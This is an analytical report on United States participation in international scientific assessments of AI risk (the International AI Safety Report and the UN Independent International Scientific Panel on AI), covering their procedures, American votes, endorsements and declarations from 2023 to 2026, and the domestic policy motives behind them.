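# Participation of the United States in international scientific assessment of AI risks

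## The bodies that assess AI risks and the ways a country can take part

Since 2023 governments have set up international groups of experts to review research on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm it may cause. Two of them now publish regular assessments. One writes the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which grew out of a summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a United Nations body of 40 experts that published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel.

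According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The US government backed the Report's first edition, declined to back the second, and voted against the appointment of the Panel's members. But American scientists still work for both bodies, and American companies still review drafts of the Report. A country can therefore take part in several ways, and how much each one matters depends on how the two bodies work.

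### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research that experts write to inform governments. They run no new experiments and make no rules. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also wrote for the Report's 2026 edition, separates three jobs that link research to policy: generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among scientists. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) counts the Report as synthesis. The Report's writers can record existing agreement among researchers, but they do not bring the field together to reach agreement. Bommasani would give that job to NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference.

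The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's AI testing body. Government institutes of this kind meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their staff give AI systems questions and tasks and measure the responses. People who write scientific assessments read the results. Committees at standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization agree on technical specifications that companies can follow, while regulators impose duties by law.

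Legislators can link scientific assessment to regulation, as the European Union has done. Members of its scientific panel can, by simple majority, send the European Commission an alert about a particular AI model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings further legal duties. Neither Bengio's team nor the UN's 40 experts have a similar power.

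They offer governments help with a problem of timing that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in the second edition of the Report. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to judge. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Panel's members adopted the term in July 2026 and put more emphasis on the danger of waiting, writing that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide. A review of the literature can show officials how good the present evidence is, so that they understand the risk they are taking, but it cannot remove the dilemma.

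The reviews go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In July the Panel cited a study in which the length of the tasks agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. By December leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Both bodies publish roughly once a year, which is slow for this subject, though Bengio's team put out two interim updates between its first and second editions.

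### How Bengio's team makes the Report

The British government commissioned the Report. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the countries present agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI, and the UK asked Bengio to lead it. The UK government (2025) has agreed with participating countries to keep providing the secretariat, which is based at the UK AI Security Institute, until they find it a long-term international home. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, also supplied some of the secretariat's staff for the 2026 edition.

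The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) is a short statement, dated February 2024, of the principles and procedures for the first report. It gives the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, including the wording. The secretariat advises and handles administration. The report stays neutral on policy and makes no recommendations. These rules formally covered only the first report, but the 2026 edition followed much the same pattern.

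Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the Chair. Each of the 30 countries that the UK invited to Bletchley may nominate one person, as may the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The nominees come from very different jobs. A July 2025 notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages lists a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China, a Sony executive for Japan, the Chief Science Advisor for Canada, and a deputy general counsel from the Department of Commerce for the United States. The nominees also promote the findings at home. Ciarán Seoighe of Research Ireland, the Irish nominee, told the technology news site Silicon Republic in *'The stakes are high'* (2025) that the role was to act as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts.

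The Chair appoints a group separate from the nominees to write the text. In 2026 the group had over 30 writers, who worked under two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. None needed a government nomination, and many came from American universities, including Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Review runs in two rounds. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the sections in their field. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. In 2026 the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate", so no reviewer can force a change.

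If members of the Expert Advisory Panel disagree about the content, the Chair and the secretariat first look for consensus. If they can't reach it, the Chair decides, so a government whose nominee objects cannot block the text. Nominees then see a near-final version and may ask for their dissent to be noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A country's name in the 2026 edition therefore means only that its government nominated someone who could read the draft and give technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it or of the individual contributors. The 2024 rules do not provide for a government vote on the finished text. People still speak of governments "backing" or "signing" the Report. Endorsement here means that act, a government's formal support for the assessment. It has political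 weight, but publication does not depend on it.

### From company tests to an assessed statement

A finding on biological weapons from the 2026 edition shows what the writers add to the research they read. In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release to see whether they could help a novice develop such weapons. The results were inconclusive, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

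To turn this into a statement for governments, the writers first had to decide whether company tests counted as evidence. Bommasani notes that the Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. The writers instead judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how open it is about methods, limitations and opposing views. This matters because companies do much of the testing in the field internally. The writers also had to decide how strong a conclusion the tests could support together. They then sent the draft to reviewers, several of whom worked for the developers whose tests were being assessed.

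Bengio and colleagues write that testing "could not rule out the possibility" that AI can help a novice build a biological weapon, and that multiple companies added safeguards for that reason. They attach no recommendation. An official who reads this learns that the people best placed to check could not exclude the danger, but not how large it is. Five months later, the Panel's members reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and use such agents, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

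### The Panel under resolution A/RES/79/325

The General Assembly set up the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution A/RES/79/325. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that receives the Panel's findings. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that day's debate. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, pressed for the full inclusion of developing countries. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

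The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out how the 40 members are chosen. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and holds an open call, and candidates disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people, weighing expertise, geography and gender, and giving "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.

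Governments had considered taking a larger role in choosing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, describes a draft of 15 May 2025 that would have given the choice to a committee of 20. Member states would have nominated half of the committee, to be elected in a plenary, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. The final text dropped the committee.

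The open call ran from late September to the end of October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. The Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026. The term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the research institute IISD. Two of the 40 members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American, and China and Germany also have two members each.

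Kumar and Palmer, like all members, serve in a personal capacity and do not represent the US government. As UN "experts on mission", all members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Both therefore remained members even though the United States voted against the appointments.

The members must give the Assembly one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. They may also write thematic briefs on subjects they choose, and have named child safety and the environment as likely ones. Their remit covers the opportunities and social effects of AI as well as its risks, so it is wider than that of the Report, whose 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The members' remit excludes military uses. They prepared their first report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings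 online, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. They called this report preliminary. The next one will go to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

The Panel publishes its reports without government approval. The UN says that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The members describe the July report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year, but the resolution gives the Assembly no right to amend a draft. The Assembly does choose the members, and it can decide on the Panel's future when it reviews the UN's digital agreements in its 2027–28 session. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific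 Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, still find it unclear whether states might filter what the Panel publishes.

### The IPCC, where governments approve the words

People who design AI assessments often use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a starting point. The UN established it in 1988 to review climate science. Governments have far more power over IPCC reports, from the beginning, than over either AI assessment.

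Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), participants in a scoping meeting draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to prepare a report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau selects the authors from these nominees and from other scientists with a record in the field. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone later review the summary.

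Government endorsement is the last step, and the IPCC (2024) distinguishes several levels of it. Governments "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, whose role is to keep any change consistent with the underlying science. The longer synthesis report needs "adoption", section by section. The full chapters need only "acceptance", which means that governments regard the text as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated each line.

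The line-by-line approval stage is slow, and governments use it to influence the text. Delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary of the synthesis report that closed the IPCC's sixth round of reports. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message. But a government that has agreed to every line of a summary will find it awkward to dismiss that summary afterwards, which gives the IPCC an advantage that neither AI body has.

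Unlike the IPCC, the AI bodies chose speed over government commitment to the text. Bengio alone can settle a dispute over the Report's wording, and the Panel went from first meeting to published report in about three months, but no government has committed itself to any sentence in either text. A country therefore gives up less influence over the text by staying away. A government that leaves an IPCC approval session loses its say over each line of the summary. A government that stays out of the Report loses a channel for comments, and one that stays out of the Panel loses no control over the text because governments have none.

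### The forms of participation

Governments have five ways of taking part, and can use one while refusing another.

- They can vote. This applies to the Panel, whose mandate, membership and continuation the General Assembly decides. The Report has no equivalent.
- They can pay. Britain provides the Report's secretariat. The Panel's secretariat works within existing UN resources plus voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public; for the first report the donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder.
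- They can nominate experts. A nominee to the Report's Expert Advisory Panel sits there because a government sent them. A government's candidate for the Panel competes with everyone else in the open call and, once appointed, no longer answers to it.
- They can comment on drafts. For the Report this happens through the nominee. The Panel has no formal round of government review.
- They can endorse the result, or decline to. A government may comment on a draft of the Report and then withhold its name, as the United States did in 2026. The Panel's findings go out without any government's endorsement.

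Other kinds of participation do not require a government decision. Scientists write and review for the Report at Bengio's invitation, and can apply for a seat on the Panel themselves. Companies comment on drafts of the Report. Some Panel members come from the private sector, though they too serve as individuals.

Access to data and models is the hardest contribution to replace. Both bodies depend on tests run by others, and the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, decide most of what outsiders may see. According to the United Nations report, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, even though the law in some places now requires certain disclosures. Some methods, such as examining a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, require access to the model's inner workings, which developers of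 closed systems would have to grant to evaluators they trust. A government with its own testing body could also share that body's results. A few companies and, to a lesser extent, CAISI hold this material for the American models that make up much of the frontier.

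## What the United States has joined, declined and opposed since 2023

The US government has tried most of these forms of participation since 2023 and refused several, sometimes within days of accepting others. Its votes and signatures are easier to verify than its reasons, because officials explained some decisions at length and said nothing in public about others.

### Bletchley and the first edition of the Report

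At Bletchley Park, the United States and other countries backed the plan for the Report, and the first full edition names the Department of Commerce. Joe Biden was president during the summit and nearly all the drafting. The edition came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump took office, so American support for it is mainly evidence of what the Biden administration wanted. Trump's officials did not immediately give up the American place. In July 2025 the British government still listed a Commerce Department lawyer as the American nominee.

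Biden's officials had been less keen on new bodies at the United Nations. Devex, a news site that covers international development, obtained a confidential paper that the US government had circulated to other governments at the UN during Biden's term. In it, American officials wrote that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". They were concerned about duplication and wanted governments to agree first on what existing UN agencies could not do, but they did not dispute the UN's right to act. In September 2024 the General Assembly nevertheless adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that included a commitment to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments.

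### The Paris declaration

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, over 70 governments and international bodies, including the European Union, China and India, signed a joint declaration. Gizmodo reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vice President JD Vance gave the American reasons in a speech against heavy regulation of AI, although the declaration had no apparent means of enforcement. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Vance had wanted the speech to move the conversation about AI from safety to opportunity (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

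The United States declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, but that is weak evidence of its view of scientific assessment, and so a poor reason to date its withdrawal from assessment to Paris. The declaration was a political statement by governments and did not review any research. A government did not have to sign it to take part in the Report. Britain also declined to sign, although it had commissioned the Report.

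The Trump administration stated its general position in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes a passage in which the administration supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complains that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. A month later, American diplomats had to decide whether this complaint about rules also applied to a body that reviews research.

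### The founding resolution of August 2025

The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica led eight months of negotiations on the Panel and the Global Dialogue, at the request of the General Assembly's president. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, presents the outcome as broad international support, but adoption without a vote is a weaker sign of support than that suggests. A draft passes this way if no delegation objects when the president asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt it, so a government that dislikes parts of the text can stay silent and state its reservations afterwards.

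A member state can also ask for a recorded vote. The United States did so at the same meeting on 26 August 2025, for a text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The text received 114 votes in favour, 19 abstentions and one vote against, from the United States. The US delegation was clearly prepared to vote alone that day, but it let the resolution on the Panel pass.

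The United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025) is an automatic transcript of the meeting. Explaining the US position, the American delegate thanked Spain and Costa Rica for "so ably steering this text to consensus", then rejected attempts by global bodies to gain undue influence over AI governance. The delegate also stated how the United States understood what the Assembly had just created: "this panel is a non-binding international independent scientific process on AI". The United States did not think that governments needed to negotiate areas of common understanding at the Global Dialogue, and argued that such negotiations would make open discussion harder.

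The United States also dissociated itself from the resolution's references to the Sustainable Development Goals in one paragraph and to gender in two others. Dissociating puts on record that a government does not accept a passage but leaves the text unchanged. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution. The American statement did not mention cost, though the British delegate regretted that the UN could not give a full estimate. The UN Secretariat had estimated the cost of only part of the work, at $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026, excluding travel.

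In August 2025, the US government accepted the Panel on the understanding that it was scientific and non-binding. The government's stated objections were to the Dialogue's output and to language on development and gender.

American officials used harsher language at the UN the next month, when governments met in New York to launch the Global Dialogue, which held its first full session in Geneva ten months later. In a separate UN Security Council debate on AI, Kratsios said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", and he also rejected global governance of AI. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported the speech and noted that no US officials spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event held alongside the UN meetings. The event's panels included people from the AI safety institutes of Canada, China and Singapore. An organiser told Axios that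 Americans had come to their events, though not always from the government.

*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Kratsios wanted to minimise the role of international bodies altogether. That is an interpretation of the speech, in which Kratsios attacked control and governance, and the Panel exercises neither. What the United States did in February 2026 makes the interpretation more plausible, but in September 2025 the August statement was still the government's most specific comment on the Panel.

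### The Report's second edition

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 without US endorsement. Bengio confirmed that the US government had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

Those facts are weaker evidence of an American withdrawal than headlines suggest. Someone in the US government read and commented on drafts of the Report while the Trump administration was in office. Neither the content of the comments nor whether the writers adopted any of them is public. The United States could not have forced a change by objecting.

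American officials may have refused because they disliked something in the text, or because they had decided not to put the country's name to international assessments of this kind, whatever the text said. The second explanation fits the timing. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and announced its withdrawal from the IPCC. But officials who had already decided to refuse would have had less reason to comment on drafts, unless different parts of the government were acting separately. Without a statement from the Department of Commerce or the White House, both explanations are only plausible guesses.

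It is also uncertain whether the United States will take part in the Report's next edition. It would not need to negotiate its return, because under the procedures Bengio's team has followed so far, a country that declines to endorse an edition keeps its right to nominate an expert.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

Nine days after the Report came out, the General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the Panel. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote, although the Assembly can appoint members of expert bodies without one. It had done so at the start of the meeting, when it named Paul Hanna, an American, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits and evaluates UN agencies.

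The UN General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

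The abstentions are weak evidence of support for the American position. Ukraine's delegate said his country supported the Panel and abstained because of one member, a Russian expert with ties to state institutions. Argentina, which had rejected the entire resolution in August, neither voted against the list nor abstained. Britain, which had joined the United States in refusing to sign in Paris, urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

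Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, gave the American reasons. She strongly objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), she said in the same speech that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

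This is hard to reconcile with the August statement. The United States called the Panel's mandate an overreach in February, but the mandate had not changed since August, when the United States described it as a non-binding scientific process and did not block it. Only the complaint about selection concerned something new, because the UN had since run its open call and drawn up the list. The phrase "as currently constituted" could refer to the membership, the mandate or both.

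The administration's view of the UN may have hardened over the winter, in line with its departure from other international bodies. Or it may have disliked the Panel all along and seen little point in opposing it until there were names to vote on. The public statements are compatible with both explanations, but they show that the United States moved from accepting the Panel with reservations to opposing it outright, and that it chose to oppose it publicly when it had no prospect of winning.

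A single vote covered the whole list, so the United States voted against appointing the two U.S. citizens on it, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Mexico's delegate said he regretted that the request had put the entire list to a vote.

### New Delhi, nine days later

The United States sent a senior delegation to the next AI summit, held in New Delhi later that month. Kratsios led the delegation, which included an under secretary of state, an under secretary of commerce and the American ambassador, Sergio Gor. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of Kratsios's speech, along with American leadership in AI and wider AI adoption.

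The United States then signed the summit's declaration. Other signatories included the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, Iran and Russia, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The declaration's seven headings include secure and trusted AI, AI for science, and economic growth. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories when India announced the result on 21 February, and found no concrete commitments in the text. Three more countries joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

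Within three weeks, the US government declined to endorse the Report, voted against the Panel's members and signed a declaration on AI with most of the governments that had outvoted it. The Trump administration therefore doesn't refuse every multilateral text on AI, or every text that China also signs. The declaration's lack of binding force can't by itself explain why the US signed it, since the Report, the Panel and the Paris declaration don't bind anyone either.

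Relations with India may have influenced the American decision. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips and other AI hardware, and Fortune (2026) described the move as a sign of warmer relations after a period of friction. Rebuffing the host so soon afterwards would have been awkward, though no official has publicly connected the two decisions. The New Delhi text also gave no continuing role to a UN body, which may have helped.

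In New Delhi, leading AI companies separately endorsed two voluntary commitments that the Indian government had announced. Companies can make such commitments regardless of what their governments sign.

### The first Global Dialogue

On 19 June 2026 the Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly for the first time. More than 30 delegations spoke, including those of China, Russia, Britain, France and Canada. The United States is not among the speakers in the transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). American diplomats may still have attended, since there was no list of speakers and delegations asked for the floor as they wished. But many governments used the session to put questions and requests to the co-chairs. The European Union proposed topics for the Panel's shorter briefs, and India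 asked for equal attention to AI's opportunities.

Ressa also told the Assembly that the Panel had relied on the Report's synthesis of AI capabilities and risks and would cite it. The US government may therefore have influenced the Panel indirectly, even though it opposed the Panel's membership. If the 2026 Report incorporates any of the government's comments, those comments helped shape a source that the Panel used. It is impossible to say how much difference this made while the comments remain private.

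In early July the United States took part in the first Global Dialogue, which it had called an overreach in February. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its participation as working-level, meaning that it sent officials rather than a minister. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. The meeting drew over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The European Commission also sent an official, a director-general, so the American speaker's rank alone should not carry much weight.

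The US government's own summit is a better indication of its priorities. On 25 and 26 June, ten days before the Geneva meeting, the State Department held a Pax Silica summit in Washington, where the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Ten new partners, including Germany and the European Union, joined the alliance, bringing it to 24 signatories. The administration will evidently put time and money into international work on AI when it sets the agenda and the subject is supply chains and exports. Pax Silica does not assess research on risks, so it cannot replace the Report or the Panel.

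The second Global Dialogue will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in May 2027. Participants in a forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue is mandated for only that one further session, while the Panel's members serve until 2029. Governments will therefore have to discuss then whether to continue the Dialogue, and the United States will again have to decide whether to join a consensus, ask for a vote or stay away.

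### Participation by body

As of December 2026, the United States is least involved in the Panel, where it has opposed the membership and has no formal part in the drafting. It has commented on the text of the Report but withheld its name. It remains in the Network of government testing institutes, where CAISI represents it.

| Form of participation | The Report | The Panel | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
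| Voting | Governments have no vote | US let the founding resolution pass in August 2025, with reservations; voted against the members in February 2026 | Outside the UN, so the General Assembly has no vote |
| Funding | Britain provides the secretariat | US not among the donors to the first report | US funds its own institute, CAISI |
| Sending experts | Commerce Department nominee on the list in July 2025; role in the next edition open | Governments have no seats; two Americans serve as individuals | CAISI takes part as a member |
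| Commenting on drafts | US commented on drafts of the 2026 edition | No formal government review; no US speaker at the June 2026 briefing | CAISI can contribute to joint technical work |
| Endorsement | US backed the 2025 edition and declined to back the 2026 edition | Reports need no government endorsement | US remains a member |
| Related meetings of governments | US refused the Paris declaration and signed the New Delhi one | Working-level US official spoke at the Global Dialogue | CAISI represents the US |
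| Scientists and companies | American researchers write and review; American companies review | Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer are members | Mainly a forum for government institutes |

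## How innovation and infrastructure priorities shape the decision

The US government has given no public reason for declining to endorse the 2026 edition of the Report. Its stated reasons for voting against the Panel's members did not concern the American economy. Any influence of domestic policy on either decision therefore has to be inferred from policy documents, their dates and what officials have said on related subjects, and some of these inferences are much stronger than others.

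### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Michael Kratsios, Marco Rubio and David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Plan describes AI as a race in which whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

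Under the innovation pillar, agencies revise or repeal regulations that slow AI down. They also consider how heavily a state regulates AI before giving it AI-related funding. Under the infrastructure pillar, they speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and open federal land to data centres. The signatories promise to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma" and sum up their aim as "Build, Baby, Build!" Officials explain the hurry in an online summary, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, by saying that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

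Officials want other countries to buy American chips, models and software, and want allies to adopt American export controls. Their comments on international bodies come under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text, in which they name the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. They object to burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and complain that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

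They ask the State and Commerce departments to "leverage the U.S. position" in these bodies and argue for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. They do not propose leaving any of the bodies. The passage does not mention scientific assessment, although the Report's first edition had been out for six months and the UN negotiations on the Panel were nearly over. It gave diplomats as much reason to nominate an expert who would argue forcefully for these approaches as to decline to take part.

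The Plan also takes some risks seriously. It describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and calls for more research on how to interpret and control them. It also calls on CAISI to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because adversaries will probably soon have models as dangerous as American ones. The US government and the assessment bodies therefore agree that AI risks should be studied, but they differ over who should study them and which risks deserve attention.

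### Risk assessment as a step towards regulation

Officials may believe that publishing an assessment of AI risks will eventually lead to new requirements for American companies. If so, it is easier for them to distance themselves from the assessment than to fight the requirements later.

There is plenty of evidence that the administration dislikes AI regulation. In September 2026 Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts this position even with that of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The administration particularly objects to foreign rules. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Vance used his Paris speech to criticise the EU's data protection law, under which penalties have reached $1.3 billion, and that the administration lobbied against efforts to implement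 the EU's AI Act. Kraus concluded that the administration would probably resist international talks on AI with "regulatory undertones".

That forecast, from August 2025, has held up fairly well. But officials have not publicly connected their dislike of regulation to the Report. They object to governance, control and restriction, and Bengio's team has no governing role. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", Nextgov reported. At the same event he described discussions about coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not decided how to proceed. Identifying such harms is a large part of the Report's purpose.

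The Action Plan says that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems, which shows that the administration understood how measurement can feed into law. The recommendation was meant for American regulators, but the administration could naturally have worried about how a regulator in Brussels might use an international assessment, whether or not assessments actually lead to rules. This is a reasonable suspicion about its motives, but it has to be reconciled with the administration's decision to comment on drafts of the Report.

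### Energy, work and rights

The assessments cover several subjects on which the administration has firm views. Tanner and colleagues list seven domains in the Panel's first report, including security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; and economic effects. The Panel's planned briefs include one on AI and the environment and one on how well governance instruments work. When governments met in Geneva to receive the report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030.

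To speed up permits, American officials want to streamline or reduce regulations under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. They also want to keep power plants from closing prematurely and prioritize sources that can supply electricity on demand. Opponents of a new data centre could cite a UN finding about emissions or water use. That gives officials a motive to keep such findings from gaining authority, although none has publicly given this as a reason for opposing the Panel.

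The conflict over rights and information is easier to document. The Action Plan told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, which organisations use as voluntary guidance. In March 2025 NIST had already instructed partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Kraus thinks that because people sometimes use "AI safety" to cover misinformation or diversity, officials may come to distrust any international discussion of AI risk, even if only a small part of it is politically sensitive.

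Labour fits this explanation less well. The Plan states that AI will complement American workers and not replace them, and an assessment could contradict that. But it also asks the Department of Labor to set up a research hub that would plan for a range of possible effects on jobs, and to help pay for rapid retraining of people whom AI displaces. Officials who wanted to avoid bad news about employment would be unlikely to request regular research that could produce it.

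There is direct evidence that subject matter influenced the US position on the Panel. The United States dissociated itself from the founding resolution's language on gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. But it let the resolution pass, so these objections alone were not enough to make it vote against.

The Report's subject matter is a weaker explanation for the refusal to endorse it, because the 2026 edition concentrates on frontier capabilities. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in an expert forum thought the Report and the Panel's report shared several issues: disruption to labour markets, biosecurity, individual autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. The administration has raised some of these topics itself. Biosecurity and cyberattacks are prominent in the Action Plan, and Helberg named deepfakes as a possible subject for coordination.

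### CAISI's narrower remit

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more to offer an international assessment than most parts of the US government, and its instructions have changed. The Biden administration launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to advance the science of AI safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025.

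Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". CAISI has been renamed again and is now formally the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the agency's current responsibilities. Staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, in which they are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also examine adversaries' systems for back doors and foreign influence. Abroad, they represent American interests, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology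 by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international standards.

The word "demonstrable" accounts for much of the change. The International AI Safety Report also covers risks on which the evidence is still incomplete, while CAISI's staff have less reason to work on a risk that nobody has yet demonstrated. Their duty to protect American companies from foreign rules could also make them cautious about helping to write a text that foreign regulators will read.

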